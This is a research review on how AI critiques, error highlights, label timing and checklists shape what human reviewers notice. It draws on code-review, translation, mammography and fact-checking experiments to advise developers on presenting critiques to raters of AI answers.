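In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs in Java or Python. The developers had a median of ten years' programming experience, and all but one were working professionals. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Most were problems of structure or documentation, but some were bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

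The developers reviewed code under three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started with a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started with a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was generated automatically. The researchers analyzed 24 reviews from each condition, covering the same programs.

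| Average per review, unless stated | No help | GPT-4 review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they were given | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Given issues that they kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
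| Total time in minutes (median in brackets) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. The means in the table give about 81% (7.1 of 8.8), perhaps because averaging percentages gives short reviews as much weight as long ones.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that developers had found unaided averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Developers took longer on average with help, probably because they had to read each comment and check it against the code, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

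### Narrower attention and serious finds

Developers who started from a review commented mainly on the same places as that review. Those with GPT-4's review covered 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for those without help. In one Java program, three developers without help raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three with GPT-4's review raised only three. Developers with help typically covered about as many lines each as those without, but their lines overlapped more.

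Some of this overlap is automatic, since two people who keep the same seven comments will share those lines wherever else they looked. Comments are also an imperfect record of what reviewers paid attention to. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 sets of code changes on GitHub and found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later. They point out that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because a reviewer read it and said nothing, or because everyone overlooked it.

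Reviewers also search unevenly when they have no comments to start from. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan's team in which 106 people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file listed than in the last. A comment that concentrates attention on the last file could therefore correct this imbalance.

The narrower attention did not measurably reduce the number of serious issues developers found. Developers with GPT-4's review reported a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as those without help. A statistical model that adjusted for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience also estimated a difference of almost exactly zero. But the margin of error is wide enough that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

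Developers who started from GPT-4's review barely found any planted issues beyond the 42% it named, and Tufano and colleagues conclude that the review biased them. We might have expected these developers to do better than people who started with nothing. If they had kept all of GPT-4's comments and found half of the remaining issues, they would have reported 71% (42 + half of 58).

That could be right, but GPT-4 may have named mainly the easy issues. In the extreme case, unaided developers would have found everything GPT-4 named and only a few of the issues it missed, so they would reach 50% with or without its review. The truth is probably somewhere in between, which would mean that developers with GPT-4's review did miss some issues they would otherwise have found. But we can't be sure from these figures, because the 42% is a mean, the 50% is a median, and developers may have deleted some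 correct comments. The study's data are public, so a researcher could compare how often each group found the planted issues that GPT-4 missed.

The third condition gives a rough test of whether pointing out some issues distracts developers from others. The programs had four planted issues on average, and unaided developers found about half of them, so roughly 5.7 of the 7.7 issues they reported were others. Developers who started with all the planted issues reported 5.6 others (9.6 − 4.0), so pointing out the most important issues doesn't seem to have stopped them from looking for more. This is weak evidence about serious flaws, because the other issues were mostly milder and their total number is unknown.

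### One comment and two kinds of bug

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested distraction more directly. All participants reviewed code with the same bugs, and the only difference was whether a comment from an earlier reviewer pointed one out. This is close to the test needed for the file-opening case.

The 85 participants, mostly professional programmers, each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some participants saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers asked participants to find as many bugs as possible, spend as little time as possible and ignore style. They counted how many people found the other bug of that type and how many found the bug of the different type.

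The comment on the first change was about a missing value that would crash the program. Reviewers rarely check for missing values where this one occurred. The comment on the second change was about a wrong result in an unusual case, a type of bug that reviewers normally look for.

| Bug that participants had to find | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
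| First change, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the missing value raised the odds of finding the other bug of that type about twelvefold, though with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 68 times. Participants who missed this bug and hadn't seen the comment said they had concentrated on the program's logic, or that they generally assume the values a program receives are valid. The comment evidently reminded people to check for something they knew about. In the second change, where participants were already looking for that type of bug, the comment made no significant difference.

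In both code changes, people who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.28 and p = 0.73). Across both changes, 27 of 43 people with a comment (63%) found the other bug, compared with 30 of 42 without one (71%). The gap is about 9 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 28 points to a gain of about 11.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are helpful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. They argue that a larger study with the same proportions would find at most a trivial effect. Their argument is reasonable for the second change but less so for the first, where the fall from 82% to 67% would matter a lot if it were real. The experiment makes a very large distraction effect unlikely, but it was too small to detect a moderate one.

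Of the participants who found the second missing-value bug after seeing the comment, 80% said the comment had influenced them strongly. Some who missed the missing-value bug in the second change said they had been concentrating on logic errors. Luggage screeners similarly found more items of the same kind after a first find, although the code reviewers' gain came without a measurable loss elsewhere.

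The researchers also tested for satisfaction of search itself. They checked whether finding one bug changed people's chance of finding a second, and saw no significant effect. This is weak evidence against it, because careful reviewers find more bugs of every kind, which could hide a small drop in detection after the first find.

A single comment from a colleague doesn't suggest that the colleague has checked everything else, so reviewers had little reason to treat the rest of the code as approved. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the comment distracted them. A critic's list of flaws looks more like the result of a full inspection, so raters might be more likely to assume that anything it leaves out is fine.

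### Translations with errors already marked

To compare machine translation systems, researchers often ask people to mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a GPT-4-based system mark likely errors first. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored the translation. Their task resembles that of a rater who is given a critique, since the AI points out flaws and the person judges the whole translation.

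To check that people were paying attention, the researchers damaged some of the translations without marking the damage. In their example, they changed the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting to "squirrels are never" but kept the AI's mark on another error in the same sentence. The sentence therefore contained both a flagged flaw and an unflagged one. Each person also scored the undamaged version.

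| Response to the unmarked damage | With AI marks | Without AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the spoiled part | 71% | 56% |
| Scored the spoiled version lower than the original | 76% | 86% |
| Average score, original | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| Average score, spoiled | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The AI's marks made people better at catching the unflagged flaw by the first measure and worse by the second. Neither directly measures what people noticed. Without AI marks, 86% lowered the score but only 56% marked the damage, so probably many people saw it but didn't bother to mark it. People with AI marks were already editing marks in most sentences, which may have made them readier to add another.

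The less reliable fall in scores can also be explained without assuming that people missed the damage. The spoiled translations averaged 52.6 in both conditions, but the originals scored lower when the AI had marked errors in them. This left a smaller gap between the two versions, which random variation could more easily reverse. The marks therefore don't appear to have made people overlook the damage. But nonsense about squirrels is easy to notice, and more people might have missed a plausible mistranslation.

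The AI's omissions seem to have made people more cautious for a while. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a spoiled one and 73% in the document just after. In *Bias in the Loop*, by contrast, people annotating emissions data did not respond to the accuracy of earlier labels. The difference may be that an omission this glaring is harder to ignore.

When the AI marked no errors in an ordinary translation, people usually added none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed little, and suggest saving up to 24% of the budget by leaving such translations out of the human check. But people who trusted the AI would also add nothing, so their agreement doesn't prove that the translations were free of errors. If a developer stopped sending raters the answers that a critic had passed, the raters couldn't reveal whether the critic had missed errors in them.

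### What translators changed outside the highlights

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators worked on the same medical abstracts and social media posts. Some saw plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights were based on a model trained to find errors, the translation system's own uncertainty, or other professionals' edits.

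The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without. Each kind of highlight covered most of the planted errors, and one kind covered all 13, so this result mainly shows that highlights help translators correct the errors they mark. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed.

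The translators' changes outside the highlights are more relevant to unflagged flaws. The table shows the share of characters that translators changed, with ranges for the three kinds of highlight. The rates for text outside the highlights are calculated from the proportions that Sarti and colleagues published. "Highlights hidden" refers to the same passages edited by translators who saw plain text.

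| Translators | Highlighted text, highlights hidden | Highlighted text, highlights shown | Other text, highlights hidden | Other text, highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 22–28% | 20–26% | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian | 11–18% | 25–37% | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights changed the highlighted text about as much as colleagues who saw the same text without highlights, but they changed the other text a third to a half less. We would expect this if they took the absence of a highlight as approval. The Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than their colleagues did, both inside and outside the highlights.

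The researchers suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast, but it could also be chance. Only three translators in each language worked without highlights, and translators differ greatly in how much they tend to change. If the three Italians happened to be light editors and the three Dutch translators heavy ones, the table would look much the same even if highlights had no effect. Not every change corrects an error, so the Dutch translators may have skipped only optional improvements. Ratings by other professionals showed no clear overall difference in the quality of the final translations.

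Some translators said they stopped relying on the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. A developer who averaged their results with those of translators who trusted the highlights might see no effect, even though both groups had changed how they worked.

### Several people with the same critique

People who start from the same marks tend to agree more. When Zouhar and colleagues had two sets of translators work from the same AI marks, the translators agreed much more than people who marked errors from scratch. Some of that agreement came from the shared starting point, so it is weaker evidence of good labels than developers usually take agreement between raters to be. Similarly, the developers given GPT-4's review commented on the same lines partly because they had kept the same comments.

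The small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* may show the same tendency in overall ratings, but the evidence is weak. The four people given the same AI critique of a research paper all rated the paper 5 or 6, a narrower range than the original reviewers' 3 to 8. The critique, by ChatGPT 5.1, listed strengths and weaknesses without a rating. Only two of the four opened the paper itself, so the other two were unlikely to find a flaw that the critique had missed. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review.

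The researchers chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much. A fresh group would probably have disagreed less even without a critique, because unusually wide disagreement tends not to repeat. No comparison group rated the paper without the critique. If half of all reviewers would have given it a 5 or a 6 without seeing the critique, as two of the original four did, four new reviewers would all do so about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). Even if the critique did bring the ratings closer together, four people can't show whether it made them miss anything.

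### When people take silence for approval

Spelling and grammar checkers also underline some errors and leave others unmarked. *Beware the spelling checker* gives early results from a study by Dennis Galletta's team at the University of Pittsburgh, in which 33 students corrected a one-page business letter. Without the software, students with high verbal test scores left 5 errors on average and those with lower scores left 12.3. With it, the two groups left 16 and 17. These totals don't show how many of the remaining errors the software had underlined.

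The full experiment, published in 2005, had 65 students and distinguished between kinds of error. The letter contained five errors that Microsoft Word underlined, five correct passages that it wrongly underlined, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". About half the students had the checker switched on.

The checker helped students with the errors it underlined, especially those with lower verbal scores. But students with high and low scores both spoiled correct passages by following its false alarms. When the checker was off, high-scoring students were much better than low-scoring students at finding the errors it doesn't underline. When it was on, they left nearly twice as many of these errors and did no better than the low-scoring students.

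The most skilled students clearly found fewer unflagged flaws when they used the software. Galletta's team thought that the students had relied on it instead of searching for themselves. The letter's ten underlined passages could also have distracted them. The translators showed no such loss with the spoiled sentences, perhaps because nonsense is much harder to overlook than a wrong word that sounds right, such as "role-out". Most serious flaws in AI answers are probably closer to "role-out" than to nonsense.

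News headlines offer a cleaner test of how people interpret the absence of a comment, because people judge each headline separately and have nothing to search. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels. The other saw a notice on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a notice, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are tiny, but they are about a third as large as the drop for headlines with a notice.

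Some people evidently took the missing label as a sign of approval. Of those asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

A second experiment used a bolder label and found a larger effect. In it, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and one group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw the stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

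Some increase in trust was reasonable. Half of the headlines were true, but after 12 false ones were stamped, 16 of the remaining 20 (80%) were true. People were right to think an error less likely when a headline had no stamp, as they are when a critic reports nothing, but they also trusted the four unstamped false headlines more.

A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines. Half of the eight unstamped headlines were true and half were false, so a missing stamp was no longer a clue to whether a headline was true. The gain in trust disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the people who saw no labels.

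This doesn't necessarily contradict the mammogram experiments, in which people missed more cancers when the software gave an all-clear. There, the all-clear appeared on every image without a warning, whereas the "TRUE" stamps left the unchecked headlines recognizable. A critic could likewise list the parts of an answer it had checked and found sound, so that raters would know it hadn't checked the rest. But if it wrongly approved a part, raters would have even more reason to overlook the flaw there.

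## Choosing when the rater sees the critique

A developer can show the critique together with the answer, hold it back until the rater has recorded a verdict, or offer it behind a button. Suppose the critique of the file-opening code mentions only the poor error message. A rater who sees it at once may never look hard at the path check. If the developer holds the critique back, the rater judges the code without it and has a chance to spot the security problem. With a button, the result depends on whether the rater presses it.

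### Marks at once, on request or after a first reading

Kunar compared the three choices in two mammogram experiments, each with 20 people who had no training in reading mammograms. In each condition they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software's red boxes were right, misplaced or missing in the same proportions as in Kunar and Watson's experiments, so 60 of the 100 cancers had a correct box.

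In one session of the first experiment, people saw the software's boxes from the start. In the other session, they judged each image unaided and could then ask to check it with the software, which they did for only 34% of the images. When they had to ask, they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were there from the start, mainly because they had often gone without a correct box. But they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%), probably because they never saw many of the misleading boxes.

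People didn't reliably ask for help when they needed it. They consulted the software for about 40% of the images with a cancer and 35% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Someone who has overlooked a cancer usually has no reason to check. Earlier studies had found benefits from letting people request the software's marks, but Kunar points out that cancers were common in one study and that participants in another earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to ask more often.

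In the second experiment, people gave a first verdict, then saw the image again without having to ask, with its box if it had one, and gave a second verdict. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place (p < 0.001). When there was no box, the timing made no reliable difference (p = 0.14). When the box was right, showing it late made people miss 11% of the cancers instead of 6%. They saw the same boxes in both conditions, so they must have dismissed some correct ones. Kunar suggests that a box is easier to ignore when it appears late, and that people tend to defend a verdict they have already given.

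We can't be certain that people found the cancers outside the misplaced boxes, because here too they didn't have to show where the cancer was. Their second look lasted only about half a second, too short for a thorough new search, so Kunar thinks a box around healthy tissue sometimes persuaded them to change their verdict. But if greater trust in the boxes explained the whole improvement, people should also have raised more false alarms on healthy images with a box. They didn't, so some of the improvement probably came from a first reading without boxes to distract them.

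People also missed fewer cancers when they always saw the boxes after a first reading than when they had to ask for them (21% against 32%, p = 0.03). This evidence is weaker because the two groups were in different experiments, and Kunar had urged the second group to take their time after the first gave many answers within a fifth of a second. The advice can't explain much of the difference, though, because the second group did no better than the first when both saw the boxes from the start.

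### When showing the critique at once would be better

Waiting helped people with cancers that the software had marked wrongly and hurt them with cancers it had marked correctly. The better choice for a critic therefore depends on p, the share of answers with an important flaw in which the critique flags that flaw. If waiting adds L percentage points to the misses when the critic flags the flaw, and removes G points when it doesn't, the two choices are equally good when

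p × L = (1 − p) × G, or p = G / (G + L)

Above that value of p, raters miss fewer important flaws if they see the critique at once.

For Kunar's participants, L is 5 points (11 − 6). G is harder to work out because the miss rates for the other images appear only in a chart. They can be calculated from the overall rates of 29% and 21%, but Kunar doesn't state how those averages were weighted. They may give equal weight to the three kinds of image (correct box, misplaced box and no box), or to every image, in which case images with correct boxes make up 60% of the average.

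If each kind counts equally, the average miss rate without a correct box is (3 × 29 − 6) / 2 = 40.5% when boxes appear immediately and (3 × 21 − 11) / 2 = 26% when they appear later. If each image counts equally, the rates are (29 − 0.6 × 6) / 0.4 = 63.5% and (21 − 0.6 × 11) / 0.4 = 36%.

| How the overall rates were averaged | Misses without a correct box, boxes at once | Misses without a correct box, boxes later | G | Break-even p |
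|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of image counts equally | 40.5% | 26% | 14.5 | 14.5 / 19.5 = 74% |
| Each image counts equally | 63.5% | 36% | 27.5 | 27.5 / 32.5 = 85% |

On these figures, showing the critique immediately is the better choice only if the critic flags the important flaw at least about three-quarters of the time. In the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 named only 42% of the planted issues.

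The break-even point is only a rough guide, because the 5-point loss has a margin of error that runs from about 2 to 8 points. If the overall improvement stays at 8 points and each kind of image counts equally, that range alone moves the break-even point from 87% to 67%.

The best time to show the critique also depends on how the critic fails. The calculation combines misplaced boxes with missing ones, but waiting reliably helped only with the misplaced ones. If waiting made no difference when there was no box, then all of the improvement came from the misplaced boxes, G for those is 29 points, and the break-even point rises to 85% even with the first way of averaging. This case is closer to a critic that usually complains about something else when it misses the main flaw. If the critic says nothing instead, the developer would have little reason to wait.

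Kunar's misplaced boxes were wrong, whereas a critique may point out a real but minor flaw. A rater could find such a complaint more distracting than a false one, or deal with it quickly and move on. Developers would do better to measure L and G with their own raters than to adopt 74% or 85% as a rule. They should also count false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

### Whether raters get careless before the critique arrives

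People who know that help is coming may search less carefully at first. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 people who looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 100 artificial images. They searched unaided and then again with the software's marks in one condition, and had no marks at all in the other. The researchers tracked the eyes of 48 participants, who looked at less of the image when they expected marks later (p < 0.001).

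Kunar replies that people nevertheless found more cancers when the marks came after a first reading. That is a good reason not to show marks at once, but Kunar had no condition without marks, so we can't tell whether the first reading was as careful as it would have been without the software. Du-Crow and colleagues did have such a condition. They found that people detected targets the software failed to mark about as often as they detected the same targets without the software (p = 0.38). People searched less of the image when they had the software, but this caused no measurable loss in detection. The experiment could have missed a small loss.

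If raters read even slightly less carefully because they expect a critique, a developer who uses their first reading as a baseline could overestimate how much the critic helps. Suppose raters find 60% of flaws when they know no critique is coming, 50% in a first reading when they expect one, and 70% after seeing it. The critic seems to add 20 points but adds only 10. To measure its benefit properly, the developer needs raters to evaluate some answers knowing they will get no critique.

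For ordinary labeling, the developer could do the reverse and show critiques for only some answers, without telling raters beforehand which ones. Raters would then have less reason to rely on the critic to find flaws.

### Holding on to the first verdict

A rater who judges an answer first may also give too little weight to a correct critique. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, much as a rater checks an answer for many kinds of flaw. Some saw an AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, while others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

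Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses when it disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those disagreements, and found the AI less useful. Radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis at once agreed with it more, but this made them only a little more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the timing hardly affected how much radiologists followed the AI.

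Fogliato and colleagues note that earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. In one, people relied less on wrong advice if they answered before seeing it. Another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

A study of teaching videos shows that experts may rarely revise a judgment once they have recorded it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

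The experts disagreed with 44% of the AI's planted errors, compared with 10% of its correct scores, and were better at catching large errors than small ones. But they seldom changed their own scores in response to the AI's, revising 17% where it was right and 21% where it had a planted error.

Where the AI was wrong, this reluctance was mostly useful. Only about one in six of the revisions moved toward the planted error and away from the right score. Where the AI was right, many experts had presumably scored the video correctly already and had nothing to change. But they also had room to improve, since their average error on the scores that the researchers hadn't altered fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment.

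The narrator of one video about cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI caught the error, but in the blind round all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A rater who sticks to a first verdict in a case like this loses the help the critic was meant to provide.

Dong and colleagues had no group that scored the videos twice without the AI, so a second viewing alone might explain some of the revisions. The scores treated as correct are also open to question, because one researcher settled them after reading the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind scores as the standard, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

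The order matters for ordinary text too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. Half of the summaries were negative, and the researchers either made these by reversing the judgments in favorable summaries or made the favorable ones from them in the same way. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a negative summary lowered a person's opinion by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale if it came before the reviews, but only about 0.6 if it came after.

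People who had already read the reviews knew more, so they had good reason to change their opinions less. But the reviews influenced people about as much when read second as when read first, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Participants found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A developer who asks raters whether an early critique affects their judgment may therefore get a misleading answer.

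Other professionals have also disregarded much of the advice they received. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) reports that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at a 2025 machine-learning conference received optional AI suggestions after submitting their reviews, and revised about a quarter of the reviews. Those suggestions were mostly about making the reviews clearer and more specific, so a reviewer could ignore them without leaving an error in the verdict.

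### What programmers preferred

Raters may not like the arrangement that helps them find the most flaws. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the Swedish software company WirelessCar each reviewed two real code changes. An AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began one review, and only answered questions during the other. The researchers included the question-only assistant partly because Tufano's experiment had suggested that highlighted lines can make reviewers overlook other parts of the code.

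Most participants preferred to see the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes. Another worried about concentrating on the AI's suggestions, saying "maybe I could miss something else".

The same person proposed something close to a blind first reading. The AI would explain what the code does, and the reviewer would look for problems and only then ask the AI whether there were any more. This separates explaining the code from pointing out its flaws, which a critique often combines. An explanation can make a first reading of unfamiliar code possible without telling the reviewer where the flaws are, although a poor explanation could still mislead them.

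Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't measure how many problems the reviewers found, so the trial can't show which version worked better. Reviewers understandably preferred early help with unfamiliar code, but they are also least able to notice what the AI has left out when they don't know the code.

### What each choice costs and when it suits

Raters who see the critique immediately need to read the answer only once, but they still have to check every complaint. In Tufano's experiment, starting from GPT-4's review saved developers no measurable time. Showing the critique immediately makes sense when the critic reliably flags the most important flaw, or when raters could hardly find that flaw themselves, for example because it depends on a software library they have never used. In these cases, a first reading without the critique would take time and add very little.

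Raters who first judge without the critique have to give a second verdict after seeing it, but this may not take much longer. Kunar's participants took about 1.3 seconds for the first look and 0.5 for the second. The veterinary radiologists surprised the researchers by spending about as long on the task whether they saw the AI's assessment immediately or later, perhaps partly because they rarely reconsidered their diagnoses. A rater who properly checks a long critique after the first verdict will probably need more time.

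That extra time is worth spending when raters can find serious flaws on their own and the critic often flags minor ones instead. The developer must then make sure raters don't simply confirm their first verdict. Kunar recommends telling readers to consider every mark that appears after the first reading, and possibly referring such cases to a third person. For AI answers, the developer could send only the disputed complaints to a second rater, which would cost less than having two people judge every answer.

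Showing a critique only on request takes the least time, because raters can skip it. If checking a critique takes three minutes and raters open a third of them, they spend an average of one minute per answer. The delay can be longer if the AI writes the critique only when asked, and one of the WirelessCar programmers said the wait would put them off using the tool. Help on request suits experienced raters with a specific question, such as what an unfamiliar function does. It is a poor safeguard against overlooked flaws, since raters are unlikely to ask about a problem they haven't noticed.

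## Choosing checklists, narration or repair to widen the search

Even a rater who reads the answer before the critique may skim the line with the path check. Developers can try to get raters to read more thoroughly by giving them a checklist or having them describe what they are examining. They can also fix the flaws the raters already know about before having them read the answer again.

### Describing the search aloud

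Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) came across the benefits of narration by accident. Their study, *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, tested whether radiologists fail to recognize the abnormalities they miss, or notice them but dismiss them. They had 20 readers say aloud which features and regions of a chest X-ray they were considering. The readers saw 58 X-rays, each with and without an added nodule. Half of the X-rays showed some abnormality apart from the nodule.

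In the group's earlier experiments, the nodule made readers less accurate about the other abnormalities. This time the area under the ROC curve didn't fall, though a small effect remained when the researchers looked only at abnormalities that readers missed in one version of an X-ray and reported in the other. The researchers suggest that describing the search made readers more deliberate and systematic. But every reader narrated, so the evidence that narration helped comes from comparing them with silent readers in other experiments.

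The researchers suspected that the narrators had made up informal checklists to help with their descriptions. So in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 readers a formal checklist and 57 X-rays from the same set. Again the nodule had no measurable effect on how well readers detected the other abnormalities. But the checklist readers' average area under the ROC curve (the chance of rating an abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a normal one) was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the narrators (p < 0.001).

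Satisfaction of search is a difference between two conditions, so a remedy can eliminate it by making people worse in the easier one. Suppose raters find a security flaw 80% of the time when it is the only flaw and 60% of the time when the answer also has a poor error message. A tedious checklist that lowered the 80% to 60% would close the gap without helping anyone find more flaws. Something like this may have happened with the radiologists, though it is also possible that the checklist did no harm and narration helped. In Berbaum and Caldwell's experiment with white dots, a different group of readers scored 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it, about the same as the readers with the checklist.

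Readers had to turn away from the X-ray to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, avoided this problem with a spoken checklist, which 20 radiologists used while reading 64 chest images. Adding a nodule to the images still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001), as it had in the group's 2015 study without a checklist. Directing the search may not help much when a reader has already seen an abnormality but is unsure whether to report it.

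### When a checklist increased detection

Checklists have had better results elsewhere. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) had people search for six targets at once among 4 to 12 pictures of objects. Three targets were specific pictures, such as a particular mug, and three were categories, such as any animal. Raters with a critique have a similar mix of tasks, because they check the flaws it mentions and also look for any others.

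People missed far more of the category objects than of the particular pictures. The researchers tried several ways to reduce these misses:

| Procedure | Category objects missed |
|---|---|
| Occasional reminders, three categories to look for | 30% |
| Occasional reminders, one category to look for | 26% |
| Two answers per display, one about the pictures and one about the categories | 35% |
| Six answers per display, one for each item on a checklist | About 18% |

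For the reminders, the researchers put a red box around one object in about every tenth display and asked whether it was a target. People recognized 98% of the category objects in these boxes, so their difficulty was finding such objects.

A developer might naturally ask raters "Is the critique right?" and then "Is anything else wrong?", which is close to the experiment's two-answer procedure. That procedure didn't help, because people did most of their searching before the first answer. They took a little over two seconds to give the first answer and only about one more second to give the second. When they had found nothing by the first answer, they stopped searching especially quickly.

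The full checklist worked better but took about 8.5 seconds per display. Other differences may explain some of the improvement. A different group of people used the checklist, and category objects appeared in 18% of their displays instead of 10%. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team, misses of category objects fell from 36.6% to 23% when those objects appeared as often as the particular pictures.

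The checklist didn't fully prevent satisfaction of search either. People missed 1.3% of the particular pictures when only one was present and 4.5% when two were. They missed category objects about as often when the display also contained a particular picture (18.1%) as when it didn't (18.5%).

A radiotherapy study is closer to a rater's work because its participants checked software output. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight hospital physicists ten automatically generated treatment plans, five of which contained a planted error, such as treating the wrong side of the body. In total, the physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later, they reviewed ten other plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). Detection of an incorrectly scaled dose, the error they had missed most often without the checklist, rose from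 25% to 75%.

Practice could explain part of this, since everyone used the checklist in the later session. Most of the physicists also found the list too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainees. They randomly assigned the trainees to work with or without it. Those with the list found 21 of 30 errors (70%), and those without it found 21 of 40 (53%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), and several people in the checklist group dropped out.

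The researchers drew both the list and the planted errors from the same analysis of how the planning software could fail. The experiment therefore shows that a list can help people find the kinds of error it was designed to cover, but not how it affects their search for other kinds. Even an error the list was designed to cover can be too hard for most trainees to find. Only one of the six with the list noticed that a plan gave part of the target area the wrong dose.

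Medical students also found more abnormalities with a checklist. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly gave half of 40 students a list of anatomical regions, common pitfalls and often-missed diagnoses. On 13 chest X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the list found 50.1% of the abnormalities and those without it found 41.9% (p = 0.04), a difference of about one abnormality for every four X-rays. Students with the list did no better on X-rays with a single abnormality, but there were only three of these. Some students worried that an incomplete list could mislead them. Someone prompted to look for rib fractures, for example, might forget other problems with the ribs.

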